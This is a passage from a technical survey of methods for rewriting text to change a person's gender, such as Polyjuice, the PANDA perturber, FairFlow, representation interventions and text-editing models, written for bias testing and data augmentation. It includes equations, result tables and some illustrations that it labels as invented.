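The closest evidence on gender comes from *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023), which used Polyjuice to try to make 1,244 sexist sentences non-sexist. Polyjuice returned nothing for 553 of them. In the rest, it changed fewer than two words on average and seldom changed gendered words. For example, it changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and still about women.

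In one output that comes close to a gender counterfactual, Polyjuice changed "women should not cut men's hair" to "men shouldn't cut men's hair". The edit changes the subject's gender and keeps "men's hair", but it also needlessly contracts "should not" to "shouldn't". Wu and colleagues' paper contains another chance edit involving gender, in which "a friend who is in depression" becomes "a woman who is in depression". The friend's gender was unspecified, so the two sentences are not a male–female pair. These examples show that Polyjuice can produce gendered edits, but not how often it will do so on request.

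*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice generates sentences without using the model under test. This is an advantage for bias testing, because a generator that searches for edits until the tested model changes its answer would inflate the flip rate. With Polyjuice, this happens only if the user later selects pairs for which the model's answer changed.

### Blanking, sampling and checking

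The following procedure is an illustration, not a published method for changing gender. Fryer and colleagues did something similar with references to Islam, and only 10.5% of the copies were usable.

Take the invented sentence "Anna said she had left her keys with her brother." The aim is to turn Anna into a man and leave her brother alone. Her coreference chain consists of "Anna", "she" and both instances of "her", so these four words become blanks. The software package, which PyPI's *polyjuice nlp* page documents, has a function for this:

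```python
pj.perturb(
    orig_sent="Anna said she had left her keys with her brother.",
    blanked_sent="[BLANK] said [BLANK] had left [BLANK] keys with [BLANK] brother.",
    ctrl_code="lexical",
    perplex_thred=10,
    num_perturbations=10,
)
```

The last two settings are the filter's threshold and the number of versions to return. The results might look like these, which are invented too:

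| Fillings | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, he, his, his | Adam said he had left his keys with his brother. | Keep |
| Maria, she, her, her | Maria said she had left her keys with her brother. | Reject: still a woman |
| Adam, he, her, his | Adam said he had left her keys with his brother. | Reject: one word is still feminine |
| Adam, he, the, his | Adam said he had left the keys with his brother. | Reject: the keys may not be his |
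| The teacher, he, his, his | The teacher said he had left his keys with his brother. | Reject: the name has become an occupation |

A gender classifier might well accept the last three, since most of their gendered words are masculine. A stricter check would require a masculine name in the first blank and exactly "he", "his" and "his" in the others. It should also confirm that the rest of the sentence is unchanged. In PyPI's example, the blanked copy is "It is [BLANK] for kids.", but one of the listed results, "It is great for kids but not for anyone.", adds words after "kids".

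A program that can run the strict check can already determine which pronoun belongs in each blank, so it could insert the pronoun itself. Polyjuice would then contribute only the name, which could come from a list. Polyjuice also doesn't help find the words that refer to Anna, which is the harder part. Using it makes more sense for nouns such as "landlady", where the right replacement depends on the context and a word list may have no entry.

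Sampling several versions helps with short sentences but much less with long ones. Suppose each filling is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All four are then right in 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of versions, and the chance of at least one correct version in ten is

1 − (1 − 0.24)¹⁰ ≈ 94%

With twelve blanks, it falls to about 13%. The real figures will differ, because a masculine name makes the right pronouns more likely and versions of the same sentence tend to contain the same mistakes.

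### Adding a gender code

Further fine-tuning could give Polyjuice the code that it lacks. Nobody seems to have published such a version, so this is a sketch. It needs pairs in which one person's gender changes and everything else stays the same. Each pair becomes a prompt in Polyjuice's usual form:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Original | Anna said she had left her keys with her brother. |
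| Control code | masculine |
| Blanked copy | [BLANK] said [BLANK] had left [BLANK] keys with [BLANK] brother. |
| Fillings | Adam, he, his, his |

Reversing the pair gives an example for a "feminine" code. Two codes work better than a single "gender" code because they specify the target gender. A third code could cover singular "they", but the blanks would then have to include the verbs that agree with the pronoun.

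Training on such prompts would strengthen the weak link between blanks. In every example, all the blanks refer to one person and the gendered fillings match, so the model would learn to follow "Adam" in the first blank with "he" and "his" in the rest. The blanks should cover only the words that have to change. Wu and colleagues also trained on longer blanks, but here those would encourage the model to reword the sentence. The user would still have to place the blanks, because the code doesn't specify whether to change Anna's gender or her brother's.

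It is hard to predict how many pairs this would take. Wu and colleagues argue that a small sample is enough for negation and quantifiers, which involve a narrow range of words. Pronouns do too, so a few thousand pairs might be enough for them, though names and nouns would need more. But Polyjuice was trained on 9,549 negation pairs and still succeeded at negation only 47% of the time. A developer should therefore set some pairs aside and count how many the new version reproduces exactly.

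A model trained on pairs made with a word list would learn the list's mistakes, and pairs written by people, such as those of Qian and colleagues, are expensive. A team that already has enough good pairs may not need Polyjuice, because it can train a model to rewrite the text directly instead of filling in blanks.

### What has replaced it

Polyjuice dates from 2021 and is built on a model from 2019. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, last checked its code in May 2024, the most recent change was from August 2022. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) lists prompting a large language model as one of four main approaches. Prompting has largely replaced Polyjuice as a general-purpose generator, and it lets the user describe the change in ordinary words instead of choosing from a fixed set of codes.

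*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares how well Polyjuice and two ways of prompting GPT-4 Turbo edit a text so that a classifier labels it differently. On film-review sentences, Polyjuice succeeded 35% of the time, while the two GPT-4 Turbo methods succeeded 88% and 85% of the time. Polyjuice's edits were also less similar to the original sentences, with a similarity score of 0.53 compared with 0.70 and 0.72.

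The advantage mostly disappeared on pairs of questions and answers, where Polyjuice scored 39% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 42% and 26%. McAleese and Keane did not give Polyjuice a code for this task, and Polyjuice often returned only the question. Neither task involved gender, and GPT-4 Turbo is far behind current models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well prompting works for gender now. Still, the result suggests that a plain instruction was already a better way to get a specific change in 2024, at least for simple sentences.

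Other successors, such as the models of Qian and colleagues and of Tokpo and Calders, deal specifically with gender. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) changes gender in a model's internal representation of a text and then converts the result back into words. After the change, human raters judged 82% of the biographies originally about women to be about men, and 86% of those originally about men to be about women. Changing women to men may have made the biographies harder to read.

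## Training a model to rewrite gender

A gender rewriter takes a text and returns its gender counterfactual. The user doesn't have to place any blanks, because the model identifies which words refer to the person whose gender changes. To learn this, it normally needs thousands of texts paired with their counterfactuals. Such pairs are rare in existing text, so developers have paid people to write them and built programs to produce them. Some researchers do without pairs and instead change gender in the numbers a model uses to represent a text.

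### Pairs written by people

Qian and colleagues employed 524 crowd workers over five months to write PANDA (Perturbation Augmentation NLP Dataset). The original texts came from books, film reviews, question-answering and inference datasets, and Wikipedia passages of up to 20 sentences. Most text gives no clue to anyone's gender, race or age, so a program ranked the texts by their density of names and of words from a list of 785 demographic terms. Only high-ranking texts went to the workers.

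Three people worked on each text. The first marked the words that reveal gender, race or age. The second labelled each marked word, using "man", "woman" or "non-binary/underspecified" for gender. Qian and colleagues included this step because people can tell which words refer to the same person better than software can. The third saw one highlighted word and a target, such as "man", and rewrote the text so that every reference to the person behind that word matched the target. The instructions were to change names where appropriate and keep the meaning as close to the original as possible.

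Workers rewrote texts to produce 98,583 pairs, of which 70.0%, or about 69,000, change gender. When several workers rewrote the same text, about 95% of the words agreed. Some of the disagreement is harmless. For example, "Queen Victoria" can become "King Victor" or "King Jacob".

Four specialists checked a sample of 300 pairs, with two specialists checking each pair. In 25.7% of the pairs, at least one of them found an incomplete or incorrect rewrite. This is a strict count, and it covers rewrites of race and age as well as gender. The most common mistake was changing only some of the words that referred to the chosen person. One worker turned a long passage about a male medical student into "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". Another was asked to change the person to "man" but wrote "they", and a third replaced the surname Spielberg with Jenkins, although surnames have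 no gender in English. Qian and colleagues had also worried that workers would change relatives along with the chosen person, turning "she saw her husband" into "he saw his wife", but the specialists found no such case.

### How the perturber works

Qian and colleagues call their rewriter the perturber. It is a version of BART with 406 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on PANDA in about four hours on eight graphics cards. The input consists of the chosen word, the target, a separator and the text:

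Anna, man | Anna said she had left her keys with her brother.

The model learns the probability P(s̃ | s, w, a) of a rewritten text s̃, given the original text s, the chosen word w and the target attribute a. It generates the rewrite one word at a time, picking the most likely word at each step. A slower search that tracks several candidate sentences at once did no better.

In a bias test, the user chooses the person. To rewrite millions of texts, a program has to choose, and Qian and colleagues let it draw at random:

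1. Find every word in the text that appears in a dictionary of gendered words and names.
2. Combine each of these words with every gender other than its own.
3. Draw one combination, all being equally likely, and give it to the perturber.
4. Store the result in place of the original, so that the collection keeps its size.

If the dictionary contains "Anna", "she", "her" and "brother", each word can take two other genders, which makes eight combinations. Six change Anna and two change her brother, so a person the text mentions in many different ways is more likely to change. Four of the eight lead to "they". To balance only men and women, one would remove the non-binary target before drawing a combination. Qian and colleagues used the procedure to rewrite the training text of the language model FairBERTa.

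They also compared the perturber with AugLy and TextFlint, two tools that rely on word lists and hand-written rules. BLEU and ROUGE-2 measure how many short word sequences an output shares with a human rewrite, and 100 is a perfect match. Edit distance counts the word changes needed to turn one into the other.

| Tool | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | Edit distance in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturber | 86.7 | 90.9 | 5.20 |
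| AugLy | 80.6 | 87.2 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 78.3 | 9.25 |

All the BLEU scores look high because most words in a gender counterfactual stay the same. TextFlint left "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" unchanged, and even a tool that never changed anything would produce text that shares most of its words with the human version. Edit distance is a better measure of the gap. Two workers' rewrites of the same text scored 92.9 BLEU against each other, so the perturber comes fairly close to human agreement, though that agreement was measured on a different sample of texts.

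The comparison probably favours the perturber a little, because the human rewrites seem likely to have come from the same workers as the training data. If so, the perturber had learned those workers' habits and the other tools had not. One habit is tidying up spelling. In the passage about Queen Victoria, the perturber made her King Victor, but it also changed "sympathised" to "sympathized" and corrected the quoted misspelling "schoocking", leaving the "[sic]" after it. The human version contains the same spelling changes. They do no harm in training data, but in a bias test they make one text of the pair cleaner than the other. A tester can avoid this by taking only the gendered words from the output and putting them into the original, as Amrhein and colleagues did after round-trip translation.

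### Changing one person and leaving the others

The perturber changes only the person the chosen word refers to. Tokpo and Calders want to swap every gendered word in a training text, so they count this as a limitation and left the perturber out of their comparisons. Qian and colleagues list changing several people at once as future work. For now, a user can run the perturber again on its output and choose the next person. With Anna and her brother, this gives all four versions of the sentence, though each run can introduce errors.

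A bias test on real documents needs to change one person and leave everyone else the same. *EQUITRIAGE* changes the gender of an emergency patient, and if a case description says that the patient's daughter called the ambulance, the daughter should remain a daughter. The audit also needs to control gender and name separately. In one set of copies, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". In another, only the name changes, to a different Black woman's name such as Aaliyah. Comparing the sets separates the effect of stated gender from that of the name. The perturber doesn't offer this control, because its input has no place to specify whether the name should change, and the model's output determines it instead.

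The choice of word also matters, and a name is safer than a pronoun. The input contains the word but not its position, and in "Maria told Anna that she had lost her keys", "she" could refer to either woman, so it doesn't identify whose gender to change.

Changing the gender of one spouse also changes whether a couple is mixed-sex, however accurate the rewriter is. If the instruction is to change only Queen Victoria, she becomes Victor and Prince Albert stays a man, so the correct rewrite describes a king with a husband. The change in the couple may affect a system's output, as may the change in Victoria's gender. Changing both spouses keeps the couple mixed-sex but changes two people. A tester can see which changes affect the output by running all four versions: the original, one with each spouse changed alone, and one with both changed.

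### Pairs made by a program

Paying hundreds of people is expensive, and the work would have to start again for every language. Sun and colleagues avoided this expense when they trained a model to rewrite English with "they". They started with 100 million Wikipedia sentences, kept those that mention a single gendered person, and used a rule-based program to write the neutral versions. With only one gendered person in each sentence, there is no need to choose whom to change, but the training data also contain no examples in which one person should change and another should not.

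Tokpo and Calders rewrite text using the list of words and names that Hall Maudslay and colleagues compiled, then correct the results before training a model on them. Their example is "Amy received her Bachelor of Science".

1. The word list produces "Frank received his Spinster of Science".
2. ELECTRA, a language model whose original training was to spot words that another model had planted in a text, looks for words that seem out of place. It replaces a word tᵢ in the text T with a gap if P(tᵢ | T) < θ, where θ is a fixed threshold. Here "Spinster" goes.
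3. BART fills the gap. Its original training consisted partly of such exercises, so it needs no further preparation, and it can put several words into one gap.
4. A classifier discards every copy that it still assigns to the original gender.

The repair works both on words the list changed by mistake and on words it missed. When Anthony is "teaching herself some Python", for example, "herself" looks odd, and a masculine word fits best in its place.

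ELECTRA can only catch mistakes that look odd. One author's biography mentions the children's books "Charlie and the Caterpillar" and "King Bob's New Clothes". The word list changed these to "Shannon and the Caterpillar" and "Queen Lula's New Clothes", which are plausible titles, but no such books exist. The trained model makes the same changes. ELECTRA may also remove a correct word that looks unlikely, such as "midwife" in a sentence about Frank, and BART may replace it with a more stereotypical job.

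BART fills each gap without access to the original word. In the original text, Amy has a second degree, a Bachelor of Nursing. The trained model's version replaces her with Frank and gives him a Master of Nursing. The result is fluent and masculine, but Frank has a higher degree than Amy, and an audit of a hiring system could mistake the effect of that degree for gender bias.

### A loss with two parts

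The repaired pairs serve to fine-tune another copy of BART, the generator. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. Tokpo and Calders add two losses together:

Loss = L_generator + L_discriminator

L_generator = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X)

L_discriminator = −log P(ḡ | z̄)

In the first, X is the original text and y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the repaired copy. At each position the generator receives the correct words so far, and its loss grows when it gives the next correct word a low probability. By itself, this loss rewards copying the original. In a 50-word biography with three pronouns, a generator that changed nothing would get 47 words right.

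The second loss corrects for this. A separate classifier, the discriminator, summarises the generator's output as a list of numbers z̄ and estimates the probability of the target gender ḡ. The loss is high if the output still suggests the original gender. Tokpo and Calders train the discriminator beforehand and freeze it, so only the generator changes during training.

Training traces the loss backwards through each calculation to work out how to adjust the generator. Choosing a word breaks this chain, because a slightly higher score for "he" changes nothing until "he" overtakes "she", when the output switches abruptly. The discriminator therefore takes as input the generator's scores for all the words in its vocabulary, before one is chosen. It could have used the generator's internal states instead, but whereas each score always belongs to the same word, the meaning of the internal states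 drifts during training, which would gradually make the frozen discriminator unreliable.

The second loss contributes little when the pairs are good. Removing it lowered transfer accuracy on biographies only from 99.0% to 98.5%.

The finished model still rewrites more than it should. It changed "I couldn't read an article" to "I didn't even read an article", and "challenging himself and trying new things" to "challenging herself to explore new things and trying new things". Tokpo and Calders noticed that as the model got better at handling words outside the list, it also picked up more of the list's ungrammatical patterns.

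### FairFlow, or a dictionary from one pair of words

The pipeline still depends on a manually compiled list. In FairFlow, Tokpo and Calders instead generate most of the list from a single pair, "she" and "he".

The first task is to find gendered words. The language model BERT gives each occurrence of a word its own embedding, which depends on the context. A small classifier learns to distinguish the embeddings of "she" from those of "he". It then classifies the words in a large collection of text, and any word it confidently assigns to either class at least once counts as gendered.

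The next task is to find each word's counterpart. In an ordinary embedding, gender is mixed up with everything else. FairFlow uses an invertible network T, which rearranges an embedding z into another list of numbers of the same length and can undo the rearrangement exactly. Training pushes gender into the first k numbers. The network receives pairs of words with the same gender, and its loss grows when their first k numbers differ. It also maximises

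log p(z) = log p(T(z)) + log |det(∂T(z)/∂z)|

The first term on the right is high when the rearranged numbers look like independent draws from a normal distribution, which keeps information about gender out of the other positions. The second term measures how much T stretches or squeezes the space around z. Without it, the network could score well by mapping every word to the same point.

To find the counterpart of "queen", FairFlow replaces the first k numbers with their average over masculine words, runs T backwards and checks which word the new embedding belongs to. It repeats this for many occurrences of "queen" and takes the most common result.

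The resulting dictionary contains sensible pairs such as "nephew" and "niece" or "heir" and "heiress", but it also turns "widow" into "man", "gentleman" into "ladies" and "Jesus" into "Mary". "Beautiful" becomes "handsome", which reads naturally but breaks the rule of leaving stereotypes alone. A tester who compares sentiment scores would be comparing two different adjectives. The dictionary also omits any word that BERT splits into pieces.

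The rest of the procedure resembles the earlier one. Tokpo and Calders add name pairs from Hall Maudslay and colleagues, so the dictionary doesn't come entirely from one pair of words. They substitute words using the dictionary, repair the result with ELECTRA and BART, and fine-tune BART with the first loss only. On biographies, the automatic dictionary did about as well as the manual one, including at making classifiers fairer. On online comments, using it instead of the manual one lowered transfer accuracy from 78.0% to 70.7%.

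Because FairFlow starts from a single pair of words, it can rewrite attributes other than gender if given a different pair. With "catholic" and "muslim", it rewrote a man's conversion "to Roman Catholicism" as a conversion "to Sunni Islam". The manual word list had no substitute for the original phrase. The same approach might help with gender in languages that have no good word list, but Tokpo and Calders tested gender only in English and only for men and women.

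### Whether a model copies the faults in its training pairs

Tokpo and Calders also fine-tuned BART on the unrepaired output of the word list to test whether the repair step matters. The resulting model reproduced the list's mistakes. Given a biography of a beauty queen, both the list and the model produced text in which "he" had won "Miss Ukraine-Earth" and entered the top ten "most beautiful boys of the world". FairFlow produced "Mr Ukraine-Earth" and "most handsome boys".

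Tokpo and Calders' earlier paper is poor evidence that a model copies the faults in its training pairs. A version they trained on unrepaired pairs, without the discriminator, had a transfer accuracy of 50.9% on biographies. But the word list itself reached 98.7%, so a model that copied it faithfully should have scored about the same, as the one in the FairFlow experiment did, at 98.7%. The low score in the earlier paper must therefore have had some other cause, perhaps an unstable training run. The beauty queen example is better evidence of copying, though a handful of examples doesn't show how often it happens.

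Sun and colleagues could not beat their rules with a model trained on them, but *NeuTral Rewriter* reports a model that did better than its rules. The rule-based program rewrote 21 of 3,167 test sentences incorrectly, and a neural model trained on the program's output got all of them right. On messier text from Reddit, the rules often failed to make a verb agree with a distant "they" or misread what "'s" stood for. The model fixed many of these errors, and its own six mistakes involved spaces and unusual characters.

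The most likely explanation is that some errors are more regular than others. A rule that gets verb agreement right in most sentences still gives the model plenty of correct examples, and the exceptions look like noise. A word list that lacks "herself" causes an error every time the word is needed, so the model has no correct examples to learn from. A quick search of the pairs before training can show how often each kind of error occurs, and errors that always occur are probably more of a concern than those that occur in a small share of cases.

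Another precaution is to use machine-generated text, which may contain mistakes, as the input and human-written text as the target, as Amrhein and colleagues did with their round-trip translations. Pairs from a word list could run in the same direction, from "Frank received his Spinster of Science" to "Amy received her Bachelor of Science". However, the model would then train on inputs full of substitution errors but be used on clean ones.

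The sentences in the training pairs also affect what a model learns. The rewriter in *Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP* (2021) made more errors on free text than on sentences that followed its training templates, mainly in free-text sentences that needed a change. Tagging each sentence to show whether it needed a change reduced the errors. When a classifier supplied the tags, results improved on sentences that needed a change but got worse on neutral ones, because the classifier often labelled neutral sentences as gendered. The paper's rules never wrongly changed a neutral sentence, but they apply only to text that fits the templates exactly.

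### Changing gender in a model's representation of a text

A further group of methods needs no pairs, only texts with a label for each person's gender. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, another version of *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, compute

s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

An encoder, enc, turns a short biography s into a single list of about 768 numbers that captures its meaning. The function f changes these numbers to switch the biography's gender, and enc⁻¹ turns the result back into words.

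Avitan and colleagues try three versions of f. MiMiC moves the representations of men's biographies so that their average and spread match those of women's biographies, while moving them as little as possible. MiMiC+ pushes them further along the line between the two averages. LEACE removes the information about gender instead of moving representations toward either gender, so that a simple classifier can no longer guess the gender.

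Decoding is the hard part. One model guesses a text from the numbers. Another encodes the guess, compares the result with the target and revises the text, up to 20 times. Even if f does nothing, the output differs from the original. Avitan and colleagues therefore decode every biography with and without the change and compare how often each word w occurs:

log [ p(w | gender changed) / p(w | gender not changed) ]

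A positive value means that the change made the word more common. When men become women, "she's", "Ms" and "herself" rise, as they should, but so do "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic", while "enterprise", "hardware" and "prof" fall. When women become men, "developer" and "managers" rise, and "classrooms" and "caring" fall. Doctors' titles often change from "Dr." to "Ms". In one biography, a paediatrician certified by the American Board of Pediatrics becomes a woman certified by the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics". With MiMiC+, Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer whose biography mentions only "a variety of different issues", becomes a Ms. Barry who practises family law and deals with child custody.

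This happens because the method learns gender only from which biographies are about men and which are about women, and in this collection the two groups differ in their professions. The average woman's biography is closer to a nurse's than the average man's is, so moving from the men's average to the women's also moves partly towards nursing. Fitting f on a collection in which every profession has as many women as men would probably reduce the effect.

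These word shifts help reveal what a model associates with gender, including associations that nobody would have put on a list. Individual words call for some caution because the lists also contain fragments such as "kau" and "1215242727", and a word needed only five occurrences to be included. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may come from the decoder rather than the shift.

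*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) helps with that doubt, because it needs no such decoder. It studies interventions on models that write text themselves. A model of this kind picks each word partly by chance, which can be described as adding a random number to every word's score and taking the highest total:

next word = the word i with the largest (scoreᵢ + noiseᵢ)

The method works out random numbers that would have produced the original text, then runs the altered model with the same numbers. This way, the remaining differences between the two texts come from the intervention. The intervention still had considerable side effects. The most notable, according to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), was that changing gender also changed people's professions. To address this, the paper proposes choosing a high-level feature of the text and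 holding it constant while the rest adapts.

When a copy gives the person a new profession, the change comes from which words tend to occur together in a collection of biographies. It is not derived from a causal model showing that this particular paediatrician would have become a nurse. So although the copy may look like the causal counterfactual of Kusner and colleagues, which includes the consequences of a different gender, it does not qualify as one.

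### Stronger interventions and their cost

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, builds a more thorough version of f. It has one function for each gender, f₁ for men and f₂ for women, and both lead to a common space in which the two groups have the same distribution. A representation in that space no longer reveals gender. Going in through one function and out through the other gives the counterfactual:

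x′ = f₂⁻¹(f₁(x))

MUtE constructs the functions by rotating the data, reshaping the values along each axis into a normal distribution separately for men and women, and repeating these steps. This can match the whole shape of a distribution, whereas MiMiC matches only its average and spread.

Saillenfest decoded 628 biographies of under 32 tokens and compared them with counterfactuals that a rule-based program had made from the originals. The table gives the BLEU score against these counterfactuals and the share of pronouns and titles with the target gender. "Average shift" adds the difference between the two group averages, and "linear transport" is the kind of mapping MiMiC uses. The top row gives the scores for the correct counterfactuals after they pass through the encoder and decoder.

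| Method | BLEU | Pronouns and titles with the target gender |
|---|---|---|
| Correct counterfactual, encoded and decoded | 78.7 | 98% |
| Average shift | 61.0 | 46% |
| Linear transport | 60.5 | 65% |
| MUtE | 32.9 | 85% |

Saillenfest argues that the linear methods score well on BLEU because they hardly intervene, which is partly right. In one example, linear transport produces "He received her BA in Mathematics Education", which closely resembles the correct text but is useless. However, the top row shows that a text can have nearly all its gender words right and still score 78.7, so changing gender doesn't fully explain the drop to 32.9. MUtE also changes many other details. The same biography mentions Mercyhurst College in "Eric, Pennsylvania" and a PhD from the University of South Carolina. In MUtE's version, the college is in South Carolina and the PhD comes from "Eric University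 in Pennsylvania".

BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, was 0.97 for linear transport and 0.93 for MUtE. Saillenfest takes this small drop as a sign that MUtE preserves meaning, but the invented university suggests that BERTScore is not sensitive enough to changes in meaning for this purpose.

Part of the problem is the decoder, which has to rebuild a whole text from one list of numbers. In an example from Avitan and colleagues, a woman who studied at the Wimbledon School of Art from 1980 to 1984 becomes a man who studied at the "London College of Art", and the rewritten text omits her teacher, Cecil Collins. A better decoder would reduce such losses, but it would not stop the profession from changing along with the gender, since that happens in f.

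### How the methods compare

| | Human-written pairs (perturber) | Automatic pairs (FairFlow and its predecessor) | Edited representations (MiMiC, MUtE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | About 69,000 hand-written gender pairs | Plain text, name pairs, and a word list or one pair of words | Texts labelled by gender, and training for a decoder |
| Who changes | One chosen person | Everyone, as a rule | The subject of the text; no way to choose |
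| Longest texts | Passages of up to 20 sentences in training | Biographies and online comments | 32 to 64 tokens |
| Typical error | A late pronoun keeps the old gender | A fluent but wrong word, such as another degree | New professions, places and institutions |
| Best use | Testing how a system treats one person | Balancing training data | Studying what a model associates with gender |

Human-written pairs already exist for English, because Qian and colleagues made PANDA and the perturber for others to use. For another language, someone would have to write new pairs, which makes generating them automatically more attractive.

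The errors in the second and third columns are harder to catch than those in the first. A search for masculine pronouns will find a stray "he" in a text about a woman, but "Master of Nursing" shows up only in a comparison with the original. Since all these models generate every word of the copy, including the ones that should stay the same, a program should compare the two texts word by word and flag every difference that isn't a name or a gendered word.

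## Using text-editing models that change only the gendered words

A text-editing model outputs edits to the original text, whereas a gender rewriter writes the whole copy and can change any word. The text-editing model labels each word to keep or delete, along with anything to insert, and a simple program makes the edits and copies everything else.

### Labelling a sentence

LaserTagger, which Malmi, Krause and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Encode, Tag, Realize*, gives each word a label with two parts. One part is KEEP or DELETE. The other is a phrase to insert before the word, and for most words it is empty. To replace a word, the model deletes it and inserts another. These hand-written labels turn Anna into a man and leave her brother alone:

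| Word | Anna | said | she | had | left | her | keys | with | her | brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | DELETE | KEEP | DELETE | KEEP | KEEP | DELETE | KEEP | KEEP | DELETE | KEEP |
| Insert | Adam | | he | | | his | | | his | |

The result is "Adam said he had left his keys with his brother." For a model to produce these labels, its input would also have to specify Anna and the target gender, as the input to Qian and colleagues' perturber does.

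LaserTagger uses BERT to represent each word in its context and a small decoder to turn these representations into labels. One version of the decoder predicts each label independently. A slower and slightly more accurate version predicts the labels from left to right, taking earlier ones into account.

The phrases the model can insert come from a fixed list. To build it, a program finds the longest sequence of words shared by the two texts in each training pair, then counts the phrases in the target that fall outside that sequence. Malmi and colleagues kept the 500 most frequent phrases, which gives about 1,000 possible labels. A list built from gender pairs would mostly contain pronouns, kinship terms and names, and a developer could remove everything else.

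Mallinson, Severyn and colleagues (2020) split the work between two models in *Felix*. One labels the words and marks where new ones should go. The other, also based on BERT, can fill these gaps with any words from its vocabulary. Including the deleted words in its input made it much more accurate. This should help with gender too, since Tokpo and Calders' method filled gaps without the original word and changed a Bachelor of Nursing to a Master of Nursing.

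The evidence that LaserTagger and FELIX would suit gender pairs is indirect, because neither was built for gender and their developers tested them on tasks such as joining sentences, summarising and correcting grammar.

### Why fewer words change by accident

LaserTagger copies every word labelled KEEP exactly. The perturber, by contrast, changed "sympathised" to "sympathized" while changing Queen Victoria to a king. LaserTagger could make that spelling change only if "sympathized" were on its list of words to insert, and a list limited to gendered words would not include it.

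Malmi and colleagues looked at the worst outputs of LaserTagger and of a sequence-to-sequence model. The sequence-to-sequence model sometimes invented words or repeated phrases, which is almost impossible for LaserTagger. Both models replaced words for no reason, as when the sequence-to-sequence model changed "Tobacco smokers" to "anthropology smokers", but LaserTagger did this less often.

Deletions remain a risk, as both models produced misleading changes like turning "in no way responsible" into "responsible". For gender pairs, a program could reject any deletion without an insertion, because changing gender nearly always means replacing a word.

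Text-editing models also need less training data, which matters because hand-written gender pairs are scarce. After training on 4,384 sentences to correct grammar, LaserTagger had an F0.5 score of 40.5, compared with 6.9 for the sequence-to-sequence model. F0.5 runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision, the share of a model's edits that are correct, with recall, the share of the necessary edits that it makes, giving more weight to precision. LaserTagger is also faster. Its more accurate version processed a batch of eight texts in 0.67 seconds, while the sequence-to-sequence model took 8.3 seconds.

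A larger model does not necessarily edit more precisely. In *HyperEdit* (2025), Qwen-2.5-14B scored 0.10 on a measure of how well a model's changes match the intended ones, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.13. Models trained specifically for editing did better. All are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the best models.

### Names and long coreference chains

Names are a problem for models that can only add phrases from a fixed list. Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired 5,000 names, ten times the number of phrases in LaserTagger's list. LaserTagger's training also leaves out any example that needs a phrase outside the list, so it would drop many examples with new names.

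FELIX can insert any name, but it fills all the gaps at once, so it might call Anna "Adam" in the first sentence and "Mark" in the third. Malmi and colleagues suggest handling a similar problem with pronouns by using a special label that makes the program look up a person's gender in a database. A label for names could similarly fetch a name from a list and reuse it throughout the text.

Long coreference chains are harder, because every word in the chain needs the right label. If a model labels each pronoun correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all the pronouns right in a 30-pronoun biography only 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% of the time. A restricted list doesn't help, since it has to include both "he" and "she". Malmi and colleagues found coreference errors in the output of both models. In their example, a sentence about a woman whose father "secretly built" something becomes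 two sentences, and in the second the woman is the builder.

Some newer editors use diffusion language models, which fill in a text over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. A later pass could in principle match a pronoun to a name from an earlier pass. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) adds insertion and deletion to these models, and *TimpaTeks* (2026) edits text with one without training it further.

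### When other words have to agree

In Spanish, changing one noun often means changing its neighbours:

- El ingeniero alemán es muy experto. (The German engineer is very skilled, masculine.)
- La ingeniera alemana es muy experta. (The same, feminine.)

Changing the gender in a sentence may require changing several words, and which ones depends on the language. Verbs show gender in Hebrew, for example, but not in Spanish. Rules can cover fixed patterns. *Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP* swaps Spanish words such as "este" and "esta" (both "this") when they occur in one of several listed sequences of parts of speech. But longer sentences contain far too many patterns to list.

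Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) use grammatical structure instead, in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*. Their method has four steps:

1. Analyse the sentence. The result is a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, along with each word's dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical tags, such as "masculine, singular".
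2. Change the gender tag of one noun, such as "ingeniero".
3. Work out which other tags have to change.
4. Produce the right form of each word from its dictionary form and new tags.

For the third step, they give every possible sequence of tags m a probability:

Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

T stands for the tree and p for the parts of speech. The product runs over the links in the tree, each connecting a word i to a word j through a relation ℓ, such as "adjective describing a noun". The factor ψ is large when the tags of the two words fit together, and the model learns its values from ordinary sentences with grammatical annotations. The factor φ equals α if a word keeps its original tag and 1 otherwise. Since α is greater than 1, a word changes only when better agreement outweighs the drop in φ.

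Zmigrod and colleagues set α to about 2.7. In an example with invented values, ψ is 10 when an adjective agrees with its noun and 1 when it does not. Once "ingeniero" is feminine, leaving "alemán" masculine scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7 and changing it scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the model makes it feminine.

No sentence pairs existed for testing, so native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences, which averaged 37 words. The table compares the learned model with a simple set of hand-written agreement rules and leaves out the noun whose gender the tester changed.

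| | Precision of tag changes | Recall of tag changes | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, rules | 97.0% | 51.5% | 86.3% |
| Spanish, learned model | 92.7% | 74.0% | 89.5% |
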